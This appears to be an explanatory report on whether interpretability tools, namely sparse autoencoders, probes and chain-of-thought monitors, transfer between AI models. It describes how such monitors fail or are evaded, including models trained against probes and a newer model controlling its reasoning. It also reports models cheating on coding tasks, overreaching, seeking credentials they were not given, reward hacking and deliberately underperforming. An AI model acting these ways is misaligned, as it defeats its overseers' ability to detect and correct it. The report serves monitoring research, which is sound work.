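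Timing was very consistent across seeds and model sizes. Strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens that each model saw. The rise typically began between steps 512 and 2,000, even though the largest model was nearly thirty times the size of the smallest. The curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. These correlations are less informative than the narrow window, because curves that start low, rise once and level off tend to correlate anyway. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks.

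The position of these heads varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, Trott found only some tendency for this kind of attention to peak in the middle layers.

Trott did not test whether the models' predictions depend on these heads, so the study does not show whether the heads serve the same function in each model. He also deliberately chose an easy case, a simple component in closely related models, because any useful form of universality ought to hold there.

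### What happens when researchers train the same model again

Bali and colleagues looked at every attention head instead of one type. They trained 26 designs of small GPT-like models, with 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained most designs 50 times and the largest ones five times, using a different seed each time.

To compare two heads, they gave both models the same prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the heads' attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts. For each head, they took the highest similarity to any head in the same layer of the other model, then averaged these values over the retrained models. A score of 1 means that every retrained model has a perfect match for the head.

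In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The same dip in the middle layers appeared across designs and was larger in deeper models. Letting a head match a head in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and even 50 tokens is far shorter than the transcripts in most safety tests.

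A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads usually have a cosine similarity above zero, and taking the best of several candidates raises the score further.

Models with different heads may still have similar overall representations. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, the activations that every layer reads from and writes to. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable across seeds than the heads, although they had to use a different measure for it. This matters for the work in Anthropic's cards because an SAE trained on the residual stream could capture something shared even when the heads that produce it vary.

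Ordinary training choices, such as the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), also mattered. Replacing the Adam optimiser with a variant called AdamW made heads noticeably more consistent in deeper models but barely changed how well the models predicted text. How much internal structure two models share can therefore vary even when their benchmark scores are similar.

### Comparing models with different designs

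Wang and colleagues compared models with bigger differences. Pythia-160M is a transformer, like most language models, and uses attention heads. Mamba-130M has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token.

The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of both models, with 24,576 features per layer, and recorded when each feature was active across a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. They ran the same search on two easier comparisons to show how high the correlations could reasonably go.

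| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second SAE trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |

The average would almost always be below 0.196 if random features replaced Mamba's. Individual neurons matched much less well than SAE features, averaging 0.291.

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.044 compared with changing the seed. The gap between 0.806 and a perfect score is much larger and comes from the SAEs alone. Two SAEs trained on the same model do not find exactly the same features, so a missing match can come from the SAEs rather than from a difference between the models.

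Scores differed between simple and abstract features, which the average does not show. Features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark often had nearly perfect matches. More abstract ones usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features with the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples. Safety-relevant features, such as those for deception or for recognising a test, are probably abstract, so the high scores for simple features are weak evidence that these have close matches too. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that existed in only one architecture, because a low score might mean that a feature was missing or only that it was complicated.

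They also found a counterpart of the induction circuit in Mamba. To find it, they replaced activations in parts of the model with those from a run on altered text, and watched how the prediction changed. Mamba does the job of the two attention heads with its running state and a local convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens. It also stores the information one token later than might be expected. In the Harriet Vane example, Mamba would store the record in its state at the word after "Vane". A researcher who knew the transformer circuit would be right to look for the same function in Mamba, but could easily look at the wrong token.

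Even models with similar designs can differ in how widely a circuit is spread. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, studied circuits for induction, recalling facts, and working out which person a sentence refers to in Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Circuits were more concentrated and stable in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their calculations, than in models of similar size with standard attention. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, so the difference may not be due to attention design alone.

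Venkatesh also found that, within the Qwen2.5 family, the fact-recall circuit collapsed abruptly to a single bottleneck above a certain model size. A developer that had studied only the smaller models would not have seen a gradual trend that predicted this. It is therefore risky to treat a small research model as a scaled-down copy of the product, even when both belong to the same family.

### Similar features in different coordinates

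A sparse autoencoder (SAE) or probe trained on one model can fail on another even if both models have the same features. A model's inputs and outputs don't determine which directions it uses to represent features internally. Suppose one model stores "this request is harmful" along the direction (1, 0), and another stores it along (0, 1). Both models work, because each model's later layers learned to use its own direction. But a probe with the weights (1, 0) gives a score of 0 in the second model however harmful the request is.

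The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If *Q* is a rotation, then applying it to both the activations and the weights that read them changes nothing:

(*Qw*) · (*Qx*) = *w* · *x*

McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m. He applied an SAE from one seed to the activations of the others and measured explained variance, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Explained variance was below 0 from the second block of layers onward. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 when he used the single rotation that best lined up each pair of models, without retraining the SAE.

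McCann goes further and argues that the rotations are completely random, but one of his own results is hard to reconcile with that. The feature directions in SAEs from different seeds had an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, apparently before any rotation, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should have destroyed nearly all of that similarity. He also tested no model larger than 71 million parameters. The practical finding, that an SAE from one seed can fail on a model from another and a rotation can fix it, doesn't depend on the rotations being completely random.

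Steering has the same problem. In a much smaller model that McCann trained for the experiment, one direction copied from a version trained with another random seed had the opposite of its intended effect.

Models of different sizes need a more flexible map than a rotation, because their lists of activations differ in length. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps, which multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, to transfer SAE weights, probes and steering directions from small models to large ones. Starting from a transferred SAE reduced the compute needed to train one for the larger model by up to 50%. Some features transferred better than others, and features about meaning behaved noticeably differently from those about structure.

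Fitting any of these maps requires activations from both models, so a developer who fits one has already run the new model and can check the result there. The method therefore doesn't replace studying the new model, but mostly reduces the work involved.

### From a base model to its chat version

Most new releases are more closely related to earlier models than two models trained from different random seeds are to each other. A chat model usually starts from the weights of a base model, which has had only pretraining, so it also starts with the base model's coordinates. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested how well those coordinates survive post-training.

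For three pairs of models, they trained one SAE on the base version and another on the chat version. They then replaced the chat model's activations in a middle layer with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The usual summary is the share of the loss recovered:

recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

*L* is the model's normal prediction loss, *L*ₛ is its loss with the reconstruction, and *L*₀ is its loss when the experimenter sets the activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

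| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Base | 25.32% | −1,499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Chat | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |

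On Mistral, the base SAE did almost as well as the chat model's own SAE on the main measure, loss recovered. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that most reconstructions score well on this measure because it compares them with setting a whole layer to zero, which does severe damage. The base SAE also explained less of the variance and needed more features. On Qwen, it recovered more of the loss but explained much less of the variance. A developer can make the same transfer look better or worse by reporting only one of these figures.

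The transfer failed on Gemma, where using the base model's SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large change in Gemma's weights during post-training. An outsider who knew only that each chat model came from its base model could not have predicted which of the three would fail.

The figures also leave out the under 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, which the SAEs reconstructed very badly in the other model. For Mistral, the researchers fixed this by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new one. They did not check whether features kept their meanings after this extra training.

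In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at individual features. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction was about 7 to 8% worse than on the base models with ordinary text. Most of the drop, about 5%, appeared when the base models read chat conversations, and switching to the chat models added only 2 to 3%.

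The active features could differ even when reconstruction was good. Galichin and colleagues gave the base and chat models the same text and selected the 13 to 17% of tokens where their activations differed most. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The result ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. They call this feature drift, meaning that the chat model still uses features the base model had, but in different places and at different strengths. The overlap is probably higher on the remaining tokens, where the activations differed less.

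They then used refusals to test whether drift matters for safety. In Gemma-2-2B, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones and called the result the refusal direction. Using the same SAE for both models, they listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the base model and the 64 in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists.

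The researchers combined each list into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model as the model responded to harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell from about 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's list. When they instead added the direction, the chat model refused about half of a set of harmless requests with its own list and fewer than 5% with the base model's list.

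A developer that had studied harmful requests only in the base model would therefore have picked mostly the wrong features, even though its SAE worked well on the chat model. Some of the mismatch may come from the set-up. Base models have no chat format, so the researchers had to lay out the prompts differently and read the activations at a different token.

### The same feature with a different effect

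The refusal experiment shows why similar representations are weak evidence of a similar causal role. A feature's activity depends on earlier layers, but its effect depends on how later layers use it. For example, two models could each have a feature for "this looks like a test" that is equally strong in both models on every prompt. If one model's later layers multiply that strength by 0.5 when scoring a refusal, a strength of 3 adds 1.5 to the score. If the other model's later layers multiply it by −0.2, the same strength subtracts 0.6. The features would have a correlation of 1 but push behaviour in opposite directions.

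Real models combine features in more complicated ways, but researchers have seen similar mismatches in them. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues looked for shared circuits in pairs of large vision models. A few hundred shared features were enough to reach 89 to 98% of the accuracy of the full circuits in both models, which is good evidence for universality. But in each pair, both models also had hundreds of features that only one model's circuit used.

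Comparing representations can help show that two models work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set out conditions under which similar representations imply that two models share an explanation for a task. Their method can estimate whether the models share an explanation without anyone having to describe it first. A developer relying on similarity would have to show that its models meet such conditions, and a high correlation between a few features does not show this.

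A feature's role can change even within one model's training. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic investigated whether post-training had caused the model's overreach in coding tasks. The researchers again used transcripts that stopped just before a misaligned action, and compared how the pretrained and post-trained models continued them. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and did more than the user had asked for more often, but it was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

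The researchers could not confirm the obvious explanation, that post-training had made some harmful features more active. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a change in a feature's activity did not show how that change had affected behaviour. They also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect under steering and the size of the change in its activity. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data for examples that had rewarded the behaviour directly.

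Anthropic did not report how many features changed or by how much. Some of the apparent change could also come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Anthropic trained on an earlier snapshot of the model. If a concept's direction moved slightly after that snapshot, steering along the old direction would have a different effect even if the model still used the concept in the same way. Either way, the old result no longer accurately describes the effect of steering along the published direction, so a report that cites it would be wrong about that effect.

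Even within one version of a model, the same feature can promote or reduce a behaviour, depending on how strongly it is amplified. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials that it had not been given. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model continue by ordinary means instead. Amplifying the feature also reduced the search, because the model recognised the danger and refused. In other settings, a moderate increase made misaligned actions more common, while a larger one made them rarer. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the risky action and a sense that it is wrong.

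One steering experiment therefore can't support a claim as broad as "this feature causes risky behaviour". The finding applies to a particular snapshot, kind of task and steering strength. To say what the feature does in the released model, a developer needs to repeat the steering there, ideally at several strengths. Showing that the feature still exists, or that it is active on the same texts, isn't enough, because the effect of steering can change, as it did in Sonnet 4.5's final version.

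## Does a probe trained on one model work on another?

A probe trained on one model often works unchanged on a close successor. It usually fails on an unrelated model unless someone first translates between the two models' activations. Translation works well for properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, but less reliably for properties of the model's behaviour. Even when the probe ranks inputs correctly on the new model, its alarm threshold may be wrong.

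A linear probe scores a model's activations *x* as *w* · *x* + *b*. A company that has a probe for model A and wants to monitor model B has three options.

| Option | Score on model B | What the company needs from B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probe unchanged | *w*ₐ · *x* + *b*ₐ | Nothing beyond the activations it monitors |
| Map B's activations first | *w*ₐ · *M*(*x*) + *b*ₐ | Activations on some texts that A has also read, without labels |
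| Rerun the recipe | *w* · *x* + *b*, with new *w* and *b* | Activations on labelled examples |

The subscript marks weights learned on A, and *M* converts B's activations into A's coordinates. A company that maps the activations is still using the probe trained on A, whereas one that trains a new probe on B with the same recipe reuses only the method. In all three cases, the company also needs labelled examples from B to measure how well the probe works on it.

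### Using a probe unchanged on a successor

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model by training the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with R1.

The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos always tested probes on kinds of prompt they had not been trained on. He also calculated each model's safety direction, which points from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. The angle between two models' safety directions measures how far the direction has rotated from one model to the other.

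| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled model: change in AUROC | Rotation | Chat model: change in AUROC | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, although the safety direction had rotated by 17° to 35°. Probes that Tsatsos trained on the successors did slightly better than the old ones, by 0.006 to 0.033.

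With only 450 prompts, the study could have missed a modest loss in any one model. The uncertainty interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, includes losses as large as 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow. The agreement across eight successors is stronger evidence than the result for any one of them. He also repeated the comparison on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, and found changes of −0.015 to +0.053.

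The size of the rotation did not reliably predict whether a probe still worked. Distillation rotated the safety direction by an amount similar to that for most of the 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How".

### Why a rotated direction can still separate the classes

Suppose that in model A, safe prompts have average activations of (0, 0) and unsafe prompts have (2, 0). A probe that uses only the first number measures a gap of 2. In model B, the unsafe average is rotated by 30°, to (1.73, 1). The same probe still measures a gap of 1.73, or 87% of the original.

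In general, if each class forms a round cloud of the same size, a probe at an angle θ to the new safety direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation. AUROC falls by less than the separation does, because

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.93, then *d* is about 2.09. A 35° rotation reduces it to 1.71, which still gives an AUROC of 0.89.

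On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% calculated from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory, and he found no consistent pattern like it in the chat models.

The same formula helps explain why an unchanged probe usually fails on an unrelated model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so they are almost perpendicular. If the two models arrange their features independently, the old probe keeps almost none of the separation and its AUROC is close to 0.5.

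### Further training can still break a probe

Other experiments are less reassuring about whether probes work on successor models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then updated the models in 12 ways. The tests covered probes for four properties at six depths and gave 2,520 usable comparisons.

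Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of probes. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a loss of that size in 43 to 54% of cases. About 14% of the probes on fine-tuned models fell below an AUROC of 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable.

The results depended heavily on what the probe was for. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, but only 8% of probes separating safe from unsafe XSTest prompts did. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the two studies agree most on the dataset they share. He picked a layer that worked well on his training prompts, whereas Duan counted every depth he measured. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that all its probes still work after an update because its probe for harmful requests does.

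AUROC also understated the loss in detection at the low false-alarm rates that operators need. Duan's probes for harmful prompts lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate their detection rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The information was usually still in the updated model. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate set of tests, he repaired all 111 damaged probes by using unlabelled prompts to map the updated model's activations back to the original coordinates. But he counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the loss or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

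Larger rotations can occur when a developer uses the probe as a training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes that the researchers kept refitting during training rotated by up to about 90° and could still detect the harmful signal. The model's activations shifted so that a fixed probe could no longer detect it. A low score from a fixed probe is therefore weak evidence of safety if the developer trained the model to lower that score.

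### Translating between unrelated models

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Each probe was the direction found by subtracting the average activation on one prompt from the average on a contrasting prompt. According to Tsatsos, these directions worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but not if their base models differed.

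In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to detect lies in one of three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC across the six pairings was 0.933. This is compatible with the earlier result, although it looks like the opposite, because Nyoma didn't use the activations directly.

He gave every model the same 48 neutral texts, called anchors, and described each new activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for those anchors:

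*r*(*x*) = [cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*₄₈)]

The result is a list of 48 numbers, regardless of model size. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change the cosines, so two models that differ only by a rotation would produce identical lists. Nyoma then rescaled the numbers separately for each model and trained an ordinary linear probe on them. Rescaling requires a batch of answers from the new model, but no labels.

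The controls gave mixed results. In the main experiment, all the lies came from a fiction game in which the model had to give a wrong answer, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the game rather than the lying. To check this, Nyoma trained on the fiction game and tested on a bluffing game, and vice versa. When both the model and the game changed between training and testing, the average AUROC was 0.821, which suggests that the probe had learned something more general than the wording of one prompt.

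The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer AUROC between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but it fell sharply in pairings with Phi-3. A probe trained on Qwen dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0 on Phi-3. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies, so an operator would have received alarms about honest answers instead of lies. The padding affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, and Nyoma could not tell whether length or the padding itself caused the drop.

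The experiment is evidence that two of the three small models share a signal for instructed lying. But Nyoma told every model either to lie or to mislead someone in a game, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that a deception probe would work on a frontier model that lies without being told to.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested translation more broadly, on 30 pairings of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They gave both models in a pair 600 ordinary sentences, found the rotation that best aligned their activations, and used it to apply one model's probe to the other. The best type of probe kept 94 to 99.5% of its advantage over chance on three tasks: recognising unsafe prompts, telling better from worse answers in a dataset of human preferences, and a task based on mathematics problems. It kept 86% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether statements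 are true.

Sycophancy was harder. The probe had to predict whether the model would change its answer to match the user's opinion. Standard probes trained on the new model reached an AUROC of 0.82, but transferred probes reached only 0.62, partly because different models often gave in on different prompts. A probe that has learned when model A gives in can make wrong predictions about model B, even if it transfers perfectly.

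Alpman and Altun also found that maps more flexible than a rotation matched the two models' activations more closely on the 600 sentences, but every one of them transferred the probes less well. Such maps improve their fit by shrinking directions in which activations on ordinary text hardly vary, and a probe may depend on those directions. A developer that reports only how well its map fits has therefore not shown that the probe works on the second model.

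The probe that scored best on its own model did not always transfer best. On TruthfulQA, one adjustment lowered the probe's AUROC on its own model from 0.93 to 0.87 but slightly raised it on other models. The simplest probes, which use only the difference between the two class averages, transferred best on the main tasks. More finely tuned probes tended to rely on details specific to the source model.

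Translation can also fail when the new model contains a usable signal. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used anchors as Nyoma did but combined all of a model's layers. They first confirmed that an ordinary probe moved unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models' lists of activations are equally long. The anchored version worked well.

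They then used anchored probes to predict, partway through a math solution, whether the model would reach the correct answer. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probes scored 0.52, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.79. Probes for trivia questions transferred well to the same model, so the failure was specific to the task. If a transferred probe detects nothing in a new model, a developer can't conclude that what the probe was trained to detect is absent.

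Their results are also relevant to using small research models as stand-ins for larger ones. A trivia probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Probes trained on the larger model scored close to chance on the smaller one. The smaller model was bad at the task, and even its own probe scored only 0.682.

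A shared space for several models may make translation more routine. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained probes in such a space and applied them unchanged to OLMo, a model added later. The probes did almost as well as ones trained directly on each model's activations.

### A new model or a new task

A probe can fail on new tasks as well as on new models. Bergen and colleagues (2026), whose work Tsatsos describes, trained probes on synthetic examples to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. They found that the probes still worked in evaluation environments that weren't in the training data. The model stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the probes would work on another model.

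In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had less success. They trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three datasets about other kinds of deception.

| Test data | Probe trained on role-playing | Probe trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
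| Confirming an account of insider trading | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The model had the information needed for all three tasks, but the role-playing probe looked for it along the wrong direction in the activations. Yoo and Skapars searched for better directions among the principal components of the role-playing activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. Probes restricted to between 8 and 15 well-chosen components did nearly as well as probes trained on the new task, but Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from that task to choose the components.

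In Tsatsos's results, moving a probe to a successor model lowered its AUROC by at most 0.015 on either set of prompts. Keeping the base model and switching from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered it by 0.09 to 0.24. OR-Bench may simply be harder, but a company that tested its old probe on a new model using only the old prompts would have missed the larger drop.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues varied both the model and the kind of task, but retrained the probes for each of nine models. They trained the probes mostly on artificial conversations, and their main test was SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents carry out a hidden side task during ordinary work. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The training method therefore worked on a new kind of task when the researchers repeated it for each model.

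Even the same method of training probes doesn't work equally well on every model. All the probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family. On most of the larger models, simple and complex probes scored within 0.05 of each other, but on Kimi K3 the simple linear type reached only 0.89 while two more complex types reached 0.98. A developer that had chosen the linear type because it did well on earlier models would have ended up with a less accurate probe for Kimi K3.

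Successful transfer can also reveal little about what happens inside the new model. A classifier that uses only the words of a prompt gives the same score whichever model receives it, and a probe that has mostly learned to recognise alarming words will transfer well for the same reason. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier helps to detect this.

On XSTest, the best of Tsatsos's text-only classifiers scored 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so the weakest probe was barely better than the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged only 0 to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they had partly learned to detect whether a request sounds harmful.

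Alpman and Altun found a clearer advantage for transferred probes. On a set of harmful requests, two text-only classifiers each scored 0.76, while the transferred probes scored 0.95. On 100 harmless prompts that contained trigger words, the text-only classifiers raised false alarms on 22% and 43%, and the transferred probe raised none. The researchers checked these synthetic prompts themselves, and 100 prompts are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3%.

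### How a threshold goes wrong

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless requests. If an update raises or lowers every score by 0.5, the AUROC stays the same, but the number of requests flagged at that threshold changes considerably.

| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless requests flagged, per million | Harmful requests detected |
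|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.98 | about 2,300 | 57% |
| None | 0.98 | about 10,000 | 75% |
| +0.5 | 0.98 | about 34,000 | 88% |

Operators would quickly notice an increase in scores, because reviewers would get more than three times as many false alarms. A decrease is more dangerous, because the probe would miss 43% of harmful requests instead of 25%, while users would complain less and the company might take that as a sign that the new model was behaving well.

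Shire and Kim's results with fixed thresholds show that such shifts happen in practice. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42% of the alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled models. The probes' AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042, so reporting only the AUROC would have hidden the extra false alarms.

The company only has to move the threshold to correct a uniform shift. In the example, raising it from 2.33 to 2.83 restores the original rates. The company can find the new value by running harmless requests through the new model and choosing the score that 1% of them exceed. This requires a large sample. With 1,000 requests, only about ten score above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

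The harmless requests used to set the threshold must also resemble the ones the probe will be used on. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from one dataset, but at that threshold the transferred probes flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Probes trained on the new model itself flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the change of prompts. When the researchers instead set the threshold on some of XSTest's safe prompts, the transferred probes detected 81% of the unsafe ones at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, compared with 86% for probes trained on the new model.

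A missed-detection rate is harder to correct than a false-alarm rate because harmful examples are rarer and more varied. On the same base models, one of Tsatsos's thresholds caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a gap that testing on harmless traffic alone would not have revealed.

### Refitting probes in production

Google uses probes in its public Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed them. The researchers ran labelled prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they wanted to monitor, and trained the probes on its activations from a middle layer. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation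 data.

They also chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking harmless requests. The threshold therefore depends on this model's scores, the validation prompts and a judgement about how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks.

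The paper's main text gives no procedure for refitting the probes when Google replaces the model. It doesn't specify whether a new version triggers retraining, how much testing the new probe needs, or whether the old threshold stays in place in the meantime. Google can easily repeat the method with the same labels, because whether a prompt asks for help with an attack doesn't depend on the model. According to Bakker and Louizos, a new model usually requires collecting labelled activations, choosing a layer, and training and validating another probe.

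A probe refitted to another model by the same method needs tests on long and disguised prompts, as well as on the examples used to train it, because probes can miss attacks in such prompts even when the model hasn't changed. Simple linear probes that averaged over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those hidden in very long ones. The design that the researchers selected missed only 3% of the long-prompt attacks, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

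The researchers also combined the probe with a language model that reads the prompt and classifies the uncertain cases. The combination made fewer errors than either alone while sending only about 8% of requests to the language model. Because the language model reads text, Google would not have to retrain it after changing the monitored model. But Google would have to reset the range of probe scores that count as uncertain.

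Refitting the probe is usually the better choice for a developer that still has its labelled prompts. Alpman and Altun recommend it, and reserve translated probes for when the original data is gone, private or held by another company. They calculated that matching a probe translated from a single source model would take at most 4 labelled examples from the new model for XSTest, about 20 for the human-preference data and TruthfulQA, and 57 for the mathematics task.

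## Did findings about monitoring written reasoning hold for newer models?

Some findings about monitoring written reasoning held for newer models, but one of the most reassuring did not. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models had very little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. In September, it reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had much more control, and that Astra's reasoning was generally less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. OpenAI found the change because it had repeated its earlier tests on the new model.

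A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, unlike a probe, does not need refitting when the model changes, so it is easy to assume it still works as well.

### How researchers score monitorability

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and doesn't flag 95% of honest ones scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

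The g-mean² suits comparisons between models because it doesn't depend on how often each one misbehaves. Suppose a monitor has a TPR and TNR of 0.99 on two models, one that cheats in 10% of runs and one that cheats in 1%. The g-mean² is 0.98 for both. F1, a more common measure, combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct. It would be 0.95 for the first model and 0.66 for the second, so a reader might conclude that the second was harder to monitor.

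To calculate a score, researchers need to know the right answer for each case. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test:

- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can check from the output. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes every test, the model must have cheated.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known solution methods. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find one of those methods in its reasoning.
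- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.

The researchers adjusted the true positive rate (TPR) for intervention tests because a model might have chosen the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. A monitor that flags 71% or more of the hinted answers gets an adjusted TPR of 100%, and one that flags 35% gets about 50%.

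### Results on the models of 2025

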